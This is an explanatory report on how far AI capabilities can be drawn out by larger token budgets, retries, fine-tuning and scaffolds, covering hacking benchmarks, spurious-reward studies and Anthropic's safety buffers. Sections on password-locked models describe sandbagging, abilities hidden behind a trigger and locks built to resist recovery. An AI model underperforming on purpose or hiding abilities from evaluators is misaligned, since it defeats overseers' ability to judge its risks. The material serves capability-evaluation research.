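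A curve that has levelled off doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit either. The scaffold ended a run when another language model judged that the model had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, 31% of runs ended with the model repeating a wrong answer, and only 0.3% ran out of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the figures were 46% and 4%. A larger budget would not have helped the runs that ended in repetition, but a fresh start might have, as it did for the agents in the poetry experiment.

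### One long attempt or several short ones

Testers can spend the same number of tokens on one long attempt or on several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues divided each benchmark's maximum budget among ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% with one long attempt to 61% with ten shorter ones, and the average on TerminalBench rose from 66% to 72%. Scores on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro each rose by about 3 points.

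Splitting a token budget into several short attempts works well only if each attempt is long enough to reach an answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short attempts did better than one long one once the total budget passed about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, this took at least 23 million tokens. The newest models gained the least from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of them did better with a single long attempt.

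HealthBench showed the largest gain, from 50% to 78%, even though its success curves were almost flat. McFadyen and colleagues counted any answer that scored above the median as a success in this comparison. Part of the gain is probably grading error. In a sample they checked, the language model that graded the answers gave marks more than 0.2 too high, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, about 17% of the time. They argue that these errors cancel out because it gave marks that were too low about as often, but the errors don't cancel when only one of ten attempts has to pass, since one mark that is too high is enough.

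*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, for up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or making code run faster. It rated the solutions with Elo, a system best known from chess, in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

On this scale, making more independent attempts and keeping the best one gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the problem. If one player makes ten attempts at a problem and an equally skilled player makes one, each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best. The odds are then 10 to 1 that the first player has the best solution, which corresponds to a 400-point difference.

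Several of the agents at first improved faster than independent attempts would, presumably because they could build on their earlier work. By the largest budgets, all four were improving more slowly than independent attempts would when results were pooled across problems. It may therefore be best to split a large budget into a few fairly long sessions. On one packing puzzle, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions beat a single session by 264 points and ten sessions by 355 points, equivalent to odds of about 4.6 to 1 and 7.7 to 1.

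The problems themselves had room for further improvement. On programming contest tasks, the strongest human contestants kept improving for days and overtook the agents.

### What retries and feedback add

McFadyen and colleagues count a run as a success if any of its submissions is correct. A longer run allows more guesses, so this rule can increase the gain from extra tokens. As with other retries, users get the same benefit only if they can recognise the right answer.

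Average scores rose between the first submission and the best one by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. A user who had to accept a single answer would lose some of this gain. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models tended to keep a correct answer once they had found it, so a user could take the last one. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

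Telling the model whether its answer was right made a large difference to the gain from a larger token budget only on Humanity's Last Exam. The larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without, or about 0.6 and 0.4 in log-odds. On FrontierMath, it added 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam to prevent easy guessing, but a model with feedback could still try one short answer after another until told that one was correct.

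Nobody can give this kind of feedback on a question whose answer is still unknown. The 8.3 points are therefore the better guide for someone who wants expert knowledge from a model, and even that figure applies only if the user can pick out the best submission. Feedback is more realistic for software, because programmers can run the code and their own tests, but the feedback on SWE-Bench Pro came from the same tests that determined the score. Feedback is most realistic on hacking tasks, where success is usually obvious.

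### Gains on hacking tasks

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on hacking tasks by about the same number of percentage points. The gains continued at very large budgets, and about 8% of the tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That is about six tasks if the percentage refers to the full set of 71.

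Single runs with these budgets are affordable. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Evaluations become costly because testers need to run many tasks several times each, whereas an attacker may care about only one target.

AISI and Irregular suggest looking for the token budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Few attempts succeed if the budget is too small, while too large a budget wastes money on runs that can no longer succeed. This measure helps predict what a cost-conscious attacker would do, but a state that badly wanted access to one network might spend far more.

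Larger token budgets also help models carry out longer cyber attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated networks, including The Last Ones, a 32-step attack. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no particular skill to get these gains. The 59% is probably a relative gain in steps completed, because a gain of 59 percentage points would be about 19 steps, and even the best single run completed only 22.

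Larger budgets may help defenders less than attackers. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested agents on the hacking tasks in Cybench and on using a company's security logs to investigate past attacks. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 76.1% of the hacking tasks with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with $2.10, a gain of 0.7 in log-odds. On the investigations, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that investigators need to choose their searches well, and that just running more searches adds little.

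The hacking gain may somewhat overstate the effect of the extra spending, because the $0.80 score comes from cutting off the same runs early and the agents didn't know how much they could spend. The gain also wouldn't apply to every model, since GPT-5.5 solved most of its tasks for less than the lower limit.

### Why small budgets cut off the longest tasks

Models need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI compared the time an expert would need with the fewest tokens any tested agent used to succeed. The tokens needed rose in proportion to human time raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1, so a task that would take an expert ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens.

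Suppose a one-hour task needs a million tokens and token use grows in proportion to task length (a power of 1). An eight-hour task then needs 8 million, so a model limited to 2.5 million will fail it however capable it is, though the limit doesn't affect the one-hour task. This is why no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI has estimated that it would take an expert 14 or 20 hours.

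The relationship between task length and tokens needed is too rough to set a budget precisely. AISI says that a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week-long task billions. These figures rise faster than its fitted relationship, in which a task 60 times as long needs at most 60 times as many tokens. The fit also leaves out any task that needed more tokens than the testers allowed, so it probably understates how fast the tokens needed rise with task length.

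Small token budgets mostly affect long tasks, so they can greatly reduce a measured time horizon. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, the best models had an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had estimated, using the smaller budget, that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a similar result from Lyptus Research. GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million.

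The 14-hour figure is uncertain, however, because the longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI explained in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that it kept the 2.5-million-token limit partly because models succeeded too often without it for a horizon to be calculated. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time. The July estimate uses a statistical method that penalises extreme results. This keeps the horizon finite when a model rarely fails, but the estimate may then depend on the strength of the penalty.

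Tokens also can't have been the only obstacle. If they were, the fitted relationship implies that a budget 20 times as large would have lengthened the horizon by a factor of 20 to 70, not 7. Either the models also failed long tasks for other reasons, or the set lacked tasks long enough to show the full gain. METR's rerun of Claude Code also suggests that there are other obstacles, because four times as many tokens barely changed the time horizon.

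### Why newer models often gain more

A larger budget helps only if the model keeps making progress. AISI found that many older models soon stopped improving because they lost track of their work, failed to recover from mistakes or planned poorly over long tasks. Newer models are less prone to these problems, so they can use tokens that older models would waste.

McFadyen and colleagues checked whether newer models solved more tasks, solved them more reliably or used fewer tokens. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks analysed, solved those tasks more reliably on five, and used fewer tokens on only four. The improvement therefore came mostly from solving harder tasks, and less from using fewer tokens on the same tasks.

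More tokens can't always make up for a weaker model. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark of chip-layout design, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with an average of 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million.

Once they had begun to solve tasks, newer models gained more than older ones from each tenfold increase in tokens on the capture-the-flag hacking tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench. On Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, a model's age made little difference. These comparisons cover only six models, or ten for the hacking tasks. Newer models tended to gain less from repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, because they were more often right the first time.

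Where newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, the token budget changes how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released in the year before July 2026, AISI's trend in hacking time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An evaluator who keeps a small limit so that results stay comparable, as AISI did, will underestimate hacking ability by more with each new generation of models.

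## Fine-tuning after release and models with hidden abilities

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, which can change its behaviour far more than a prompt can. OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 improved the model much more than METR's later work on scaffolds did, and the fine-tuning methods in the 2023 survey usually used less than 1% of the original training compute. But published gains from fine-tuning are hard to interpret because many are measured against a baseline score that was too low.

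### Mathematical gains from correct and random rewards

OLMoE, a small open model, raised its average evaluation score from 35 to 48 between its first and second versions, according to Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. If the scores are percentages, the gain is 0.54 in log-odds. Its developers kept most of the original training and changed only the later stages.

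Much of the recent work on mathematics uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used this method to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 29.1 percentage points.

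Repeating the training with random rewards still raised the score by 21.4 points, nearly three quarters of the original gain. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the model can't have learned new mathematics from them. The gain must have come from abilities the model already had, from memorised answers, or from a flaw in the first test.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes three competing explanations:

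- The training algorithm strengthens existing habits. It limits how far each update can change the model, and Shao and colleagues argue that this limit favours common behaviours even when the reward is meaningless. Qwen's habit was to reason by writing program code without running it. After training with spurious rewards, the share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%.
- The model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, could reconstruct only 3.8%.
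- The gains depend on how strong the model is to begin with. Researchers who favour this explanation argue that the algorithm's bias is too small to matter, and they found gains in some models outside the Qwen family.

The review calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. Memorisation probably explains at least part of the gain, since the benefit of random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics contest. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains, which suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning improves the model's mathematics, though by less than the MATH-500 scores imply.

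Random rewards may still be useful for finding unused ability. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an open model, OLMo-2, on strings of random tokens with random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the random text, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. The text and rewards contained no mathematics, so the instruction must have made the difference, presumably by prompting behaviour that training could then reinforce. The researchers propose using this kind of training to see how far a model can improve without being told which answers are right.

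### Starting scores that were too low

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They found that most of the papers reported a much lower score for the untrained model than its developer or a standardised evaluation had. In several cases, the trained model's score was lower than the untrained model's score when measured correctly. They suspect the low starting scores came from ordinary testing mistakes, such as cutting off long answers, using the wrong sampling settings, or failing to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format.

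In *Spurious Rewards*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at about 49% on MATH-500. A standardised evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues put the same model at about 64%. The choice of starting score makes a large difference to the gain:

| Reward used in training | Approximate final score | Gain in log-odds from 49% | Gain in log-odds from 64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Random | 70% | 0.9 | 0.3 |

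The last column is accurate only if a better test would leave the trained model's score unchanged. If a better test would raise that score too, training helped more than the column shows. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not retest the trained models, so their comparison can't show whether it would. They asked researchers to release the weights and individual answers in future.

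Some evidence suggests that a better test would raise the untrained model's score more than the trained model's. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen's base models did much worse when testers wrapped each question in the official chat template, a fixed set of markers that separates the user's text from the model's. Reinforcement learning gives the model practice with this format, so part of its apparent progress in mathematics may be that it has got used to the template. The version that Qwen's developers had already trained to follow instructions gained little from the same reinforcement learning.

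*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) separates better answers from better formatting without retraining any models. Many scoring programs look for the final answer inside a box, which the model draws with a typesetting command. Lyu collected answers from models before and after reinforcement learning, then scored them twice, once with public scoring programs and once with a program that accepts any clearly stated answer.

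On 500 school science questions, a program that read only boxed answers measured a gain of 30.6 points from training, while Lyu's program measured 9.8 points on the same outputs. On one question about a runner's speed, for example, both models chose option B, but the first program marked the untrained model wrong because it hadn't put its answer in a box.

Four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models showed a clear gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. Their average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 with Lyu's program, so 82% of it came from formatting. The estimate was 77% when other language models read a sample of the answers. Even when the prompt asked for the answer in a box, formatting accounted for 79% of the gain.

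These percentages shouldn't be used to correct published results, because Lyu chose the prompts and applied some of the scoring programs to tests they weren't written for. A pair of 32-billion-weight models showed almost no gain from formatting. Formatting also explains little of the gain on the mathematics problems, where both the trained and untrained models boxed 96% to 97% of the answers that Lyu's program could read.

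The scores after training can also be wrong. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, retested several trained models with the same settings, averaging scores over 32 answers per problem. On AIME 2024, six of seven models scored lower than their developers had reported, by between 1.3 points and 15.8 points (from 46.7% to 30.9%). On other tests, more scores rose than fell.

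Tu and colleagues estimate that random variation and sampling settings alone can shift AIME scores by 3 to 5 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a drop of nearly 16 points. The retests covered only models that had already been trained, so they show that some final scores were too high but not how much each model gained.

Training can also raise a score by making a model more willing to answer. Tu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 questions unanswered on a factual test, compared with 76 for a related model fine-tuned to reason. On the questions both models answered, their accuracy was almost the same (17.4% and 17.5%). A model that guesses more will score higher on a test that doesn't penalise wrong answers, but it will also give its users more wrong answers.

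METR would call many of these problems spurious failures. If testers fix them before publishing a first score, fine-tuning will appear to add less. If they don't, only part of the later gain will come from training. The rest will come from making up for a bad test, which someone could do without changing any weights.

### Recovering an ability hidden behind a password

In an ordinary fine-tuning study, researchers don't know the highest score the model could have reached. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding an ability they had already measured, so they could try to recover it and see how much was still missing.

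They distinguish between possessing an ability and exhibiting it. A model exhibits an ability if it answers a representative set of questions well. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it exhibit the ability, where a reasonable prompt can't itself supply the ability. For example, asking the model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt isn't.

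The researchers hid an ability by training a capable model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to copy a much weaker model's answers otherwise. For programming, the capable model had 7 billion weights and the weak one had 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the strong answers without the password, and compared the results with the model's score when it had the password.

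Fine-tuning on good examples worked very well. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and competition mathematics, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. When the task was to explain errors in code, training on reference explanations left the model well below its original performance, probably because the researchers had used reinforcement learning to make it unusually good at this task before hiding the ability.

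Training on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and training on some subjects often restored performance on others that had different passwords. But the model recovered much less when the researchers trained it on a subject where they had never hidden its ability. An evaluator who trains a model on harmless tasks may therefore fail to recover an ability that a developer has hidden only on dangerous ones.

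The locked model recovered less of its ability when the examples were poor. When the researchers trained it on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, it became better than Llama but often stayed far below its own score with the password, however many examples it saw. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that this choice of examples weakens what Anthropic could conclude from a low score.

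The same problem will arise when models become better than the people who write the examples. Reinforcement learning is an alternative if nobody can write a good answer but someone can recognise one. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 solutions, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times, for 32,000 solutions in all. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining code errors.

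Reinforcement learning worked only if the locked model sometimes succeeded. In mathematics, the locked model had learned to copy a weak model that almost never found good solutions, so there was little to reward and training recovered less of the ability. When the researchers locked a model so that it produced random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing. An evaluator who sees no improvement after such training therefore can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or just never happened to use it during training.

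### Prompting, steering and stronger locks

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compares fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering, two methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. Activation steering changes the numbers the model computes as it runs, to push it towards a certain behaviour. The researchers tried these methods on ordinary password-locked models and on models with a stronger lock.

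The stronger lock uses a technique called circuit-breaking. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explains that circuit-breaking trains both the model's answers and its internal representations to differ when the password is missing. This should make the lock harder to undo than one that only changes the answers.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the models with the stronger lock. Combining methods seemed to help. The researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators can do it.

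The 2026 work also used prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. This recovered part of the hidden ability without any examples or training. The researchers then compared the model's internal activity with and without the prefilled text to find components that might be suppressing its performance. They avoided using the password because an evaluator who knew it would not need elicitation.

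### Why a hidden ability may be easier to recover

Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why results from password-locked models may not apply to ordinary ones. The lock can be a simple rule that switches between two ways of answering, while an ordinary model may underperform for many reasons at once, and those reasons may change from task to task.

The hidden ability is also unusually prominent because the researchers trained most of the models to do the task well before locking them, so even a little training may be enough to bring it back. The weak answers were also an attempt to copy strong ones, so reinforcement learning usually had some successes to build on, whereas an untrained ability might never appear during practice.

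Other differences mean the experiments overstate how easily an auditor could detect deliberate deception. A developer who wanted to mislead an auditor could train the model to resist fine-tuning, but Greenblatt and colleagues did not try this. They trained some very small models to be locked from the start, and these took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked later. The number of examples was still small, but the models were doing a toy task, applying simple functions to short lists of digits.

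Locked models are also a poor guide to the largest gains among the retested models. The password experiments test whether an evaluator can recover an ability that a prompt could already bring out, and Greenblatt and colleagues exclude gains from tools and from training that teaches new skills. In Meta's hacking test, for example, GPT-4 Turbo lacked a debugger, and a few good examples would not have given it one.

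The experiments are most relevant when a model performs below its ability, either because its developer trained it to refuse or because it is underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In those cases, fine-tuning on a small set of good examples may recover most of the missing performance, so an evaluator who hasn't tried it has little reason to trust a low score.

### Telling elicitation from teaching

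When fine-tuning raises a score, the amount of training it took gives some evidence about where the ability came from. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) trained only a few randomly chosen parameters and compared the gain with that from full fine-tuning.

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of that gain, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Across several kinds of task and model, the recovered share followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters increased. In a model with 7 billion weights, 10,000 parameters would be one in every 700,000. So few numbers can't store much new knowledge, which suggests that most of the ability was already in the model.

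*Bits That Count* (2026) instead measures excess description length, the number of bits of generally useful information that a model absorbs from its training data. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to the same level, and sometimes took only one example. In controlled experiments, the pattern depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

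Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. Interconnects argues that it mostly brings out existing behaviour, because a few thousand problems can improve a model's mathematics more than millions of worked examples did in earlier studies. But Interconnects accepts that post-training can teach new skills, and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

Tu and colleagues describe conflicting evidence on whether training gives a model new abilities. When researchers give the original model as many attempts as the trained one, the gap between them often shrinks or disappears, which suggests that training made the model better at picking solutions it could already find. In other studies, models trained for longer found solutions that the original model did not find in repeated attempts, and they improved most on problems where the original had struggled.

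For a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights, an ability added by fine-tuning can be as dangerous as a hidden one that fine-tuning brings out. Almost anyone with the weights could bring out a hidden ability if a handful of examples is enough, but teaching a new one may require data and expertise that few attackers have.

### The best fine-tuned models for a given amount of training

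The results of experiments on one model depend on the skill of the team running them. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked instead at what thousands of teams had achieved. They combined about 5,000 existing results with more than 2,000 new ones, mostly for open-weight models that people had fine-tuned in many different ways. For each of six tests, they estimated how the best scores rose with the compute used for the original model's initial training.

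They defined "best" as the 98th percentile, the score that 98% of models with similar training compute fall below. The maximum would depend too heavily on how many models people had tried and on single suspicious results. For example, one fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose name includes "Benchmaxx", scored 48% on hard mathematics problems, while the next best version scored 8%.

Quantile regression fits such a curve by penalising errors unequally in the two directions. If a model's score is r above the curve, the penalty is 0.98r, and if it is r below, the penalty is 0.02r. Ordinary regression penalises errors equally in both directions, so its curve follows the middle of the data.

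Suppose 100 models had the same training compute and five of them scored above the curve. Raising the curve by one point would reduce the total penalty for those five by 4.9 and increase the total for the other 95 by 1.9, so the fit would improve. If only one model were above the curve, raising the curve would reduce that model's penalty by 0.98 and increase the total for the others by 1.98, so the curve should be lowered. With two models above, the two changes are equal, at 1.96. The best fit therefore has 2% of the models above the curve.

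Zhang and colleagues gave the curve an S shape, known as a sigmoid:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and q(z) is the 98th-percentile score. The curve rises from a floor of y₀ towards a ceiling of y₀ + L. The value of β, which can't be negative, sets how steeply it rises, and *a* shifts it left or right. More flexible curves did no better at predicting later models.

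Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curves held over time by dividing the leaderboard results into four periods, fitting a curve to each of the first three, and checking it against the next period. The table gives the fitted score, based on all the leaderboard data, for a model trained with 10²⁴ calculations.

| Test | 98th-percentile score | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83% | Some early rise |
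| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge in many subjects) | 56% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in MATH) | 54% | Rising |
| MuSR (reasoning in several steps) | 54% | Stable |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 42% | Stable |

On the four stable tests, the share of later models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This measures how many models beat the curve, not how much the best scores changed. A test would still count as stable if 4% of later models beat the curve, twice the expected share. The last three periods were only three months each, so the check mostly shows that a curve works for the next few months.

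An older version of the leaderboard, with different tests, was less stable. The best scores on some tests, including school mathematics, rose a lot between the first two periods and then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these tests had become too easy or that training data contained their answers.

The curves also show that models with only their initial training scored close to the 98th percentile for fine-tuned models on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Fine-tuning therefore seems to add little factual knowledge but can greatly improve how a model reasons and follows instructions.

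Scores have also risen among models of the same size. Between the earliest and latest data, the 98th percentile score for models with 13 billion weights rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These increases reflect better initial training as well as better fine-tuning, since developers now train models of a given size on far more text, so they can't be used to estimate how much any one model improved after release.

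### New fine-tuning of old models

In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues came close to measuring a gap across a whole population of models. The leaderboard closed in March 2025, but people continued to fine-tune the models it listed. Zhang and colleagues tested many of these later versions and plotted them separately from models built on newer families. The old models' initial training was finished, so any rise in their best scores should come mainly from better fine-tuning.

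The curves fitted to the leaderboard stayed above the best later results on nearly all the tests, so on those tests about a year of further work on the old models added little to what the best earlier teams had achieved. The main exceptions were on MATH Level 5, where scores rose for the models with the most training compute but showed little sign of rising for smaller models. Some of the higher scores came from models in new families, so better fine-tuning may explain only part of the rise.

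This is some of the best evidence that gains from fine-tuning eventually level off, but the starting point was already very high. A curve at the 98th percentile reflects the best of many attempts, so a model whose developer reported a score from one attempt could gain a lot after release and still end up below the curve. The comparison suggests a limit on how much later teams can add to the best earlier work, and that amount is smaller than the elicitation gap of a typical new model.

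The old models may also have improved less because the strongest teams had moved on to newer ones. Zhang and colleagues ran their additional models on the leaderboard's standard tests, so the comparison leaves out any gains from better scaffolds and larger token budgets.

It is also unclear how well the curves apply to the most advanced models. Among leading companies' models with known training compute, scores on the hardest GPQA questions followed a similar S-shaped curve, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a practice version of AIME showed no clear relationship with compute. An evaluator therefore can't use training compute alone to predict how well such a model could do at mathematics.

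## Expert estimates and the safety margins built on them

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows what users will eventually be able to do with it. Developers rarely publish numerical estimates of this, but Anthropic did in a May 2024 report on its safety tests of Claude 3 Opus. Its teams estimated how likely the model was to cross several warning thresholds after three more months of work on elicitation, with no further pretraining (the main stage of training).

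### The 2024 forecast for Claude 3 Opus

Anthropic set warning lines, called yellow lines, below the level of ability it considered dangerous. If a model passed one, the company would have to pause training and deployment until it had stronger safeguards or had shown with new tests that the model was still below the dangerous level. The teams put the chance of passing the autonomy line, which concerns a model's ability to acquire resources and keep itself running without human help, at about 30%. They put the chance at 30% for at least one of the lines on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and at 5% for cyberattacks.

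Given these figures, the chance of passing at least one line is between 30% and 65%, depending on how closely the outcomes are linked. If the outcomes are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.95, or 53%. By its own estimates, Anthropic faced a substantial chance that better elicitation alone would force a pause within three months.

These estimates are less reliable than they look. An Anthropic employee who contributed to them later said that their own answers accounted for not knowing which warning lines the company would write for its next round of tests. Colleagues may have been thinking of the existing lines, so the 30% may combine answers to two different questions. The same employee had learned in forecasting training to avoid very low probabilities, which may have raised the figure for cyberattacks.

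Later results don't offer a clean check on the 30% forecast, which would require retesting Claude 3 Opus against the same lines after three months of elicitation. Anthropic instead changed its autonomy tests and, in October 2024, stopped treating the original autonomy threshold as a trigger for stronger safeguards. People also disagreed about what the old line had meant. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion, a critic argued that under the original policy a model that passed it was dangerous by definition, while a reply defended Anthropic's use of "yellow line" as a mere difference in terminology. Anthropic has since introduced stronger safeguards, but they protect newer models and so don't show whether the forecast was accurate. Even a perfect retest would be weak evidence of its accuracy, because a 30% forecast is compatible with either outcome.

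The employee was asked how high the probability would have to be before Anthropic treated a warning line as already crossed, and replied that the company could reasonably continue almost regardless of the forecast. The employee argued that the warning lines were themselves a buffer, with a second buffer between them and real danger. The employee also said that the forecasts were meant to show where the company needed harder tests or more research on elicitation, and that tying a pause to them might distort them. This defence is reasonable only if the buffers were large enough.

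### The sixfold buffer of 2023

Anthropic (2023) described the second buffer in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules that match safeguards to a model's abilities. The company measured the buffer in effective compute, which is roughly the training compute a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. It aimed to get a warning from its tests when a model had a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

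The sixfold buffer was mainly meant to keep training from overshooting between tests. If a model falls just short of the warning line, its effective compute may have quadrupled by the next test, which leaves a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, before it becomes dangerous. That remaining factor has to cover both training that continues during the test and any enhancements users add later. Davidson and colleagues' survey, which came out three months after the policy and also called for a safety buffer, found that single enhancements were typically equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute.

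The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic meant to test with the best elicitation methods it knew, so the buffer only had to cover further gains. A model that stopped training right after its test would also still have the full factor of 6. But even 6 is less than Epoch AI's central estimate of 10 for reasoning training, which arrived a year later.

Effective compute was also a poor unit for the buffer. Anthropic proposed tracking it through measures such as how well a model predicts text, which a better scaffold doesn't change. Scaffolding improvements could therefore use up the buffer undetected until the next round of tests.

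Two other rules in the 2023 policy dealt with elicitation more directly. Under one of them, Anthropic would count a model as dangerous if post-training costing less than 1% of its total training cost could give it a dangerous ability. This limit would have covered most of the fine-tuning methods in Davidson and colleagues' survey. But an attacker's budget isn't tied to what the developer spent on training, and the rule left out the cost of running the model for longer.

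The other rule applied to the autonomy tests, which used tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, and set the threshold at passing half the tasks. The company expected that a model with a 10% success rate could easily be improved to a much higher one.

Raising a success rate from 10% to 50% is a gain of 2.2 in log-odds. That is far more than the 0.3 to 1 that later teams usually gained over a competent first test, though less than the 3.4 and 3.8 gained over badly handicapped ones. Of all Anthropic's early margins, this one fits the measured gains best. It is noisy, since a task with a true success rate of 10% has only a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). It also provides no margin for a model that fails every time because its scaffold lacks a tool it needs.

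Anthropic also planned for the possibility that a released model would turn out to be more capable than its tests had shown. The company would stop offering the model to new customers and review existing uses for serious risks. It expected the buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

### From a buffer to a calendar

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer and the 1% rule in October 2024. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required a full reassessment of a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. The company counted months because it had no way to measure how much those improvements added.

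The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. Testing every three months had forced teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness, and new research could make detailed rules outdated. Anthropic also judged the science of evaluation too immature to determine exactly how large a buffer should be.

The 2024 policy set a looser standard instead. Evaluators had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold unless widely accessible enhancements improved surprisingly fast. These enhancements were techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or much custom infrastructure. The standard would therefore not cover a state with a private database of software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said it included headroom in case someone stole the model or fine-tuned it through the company's service in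 the following months, but conceded that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

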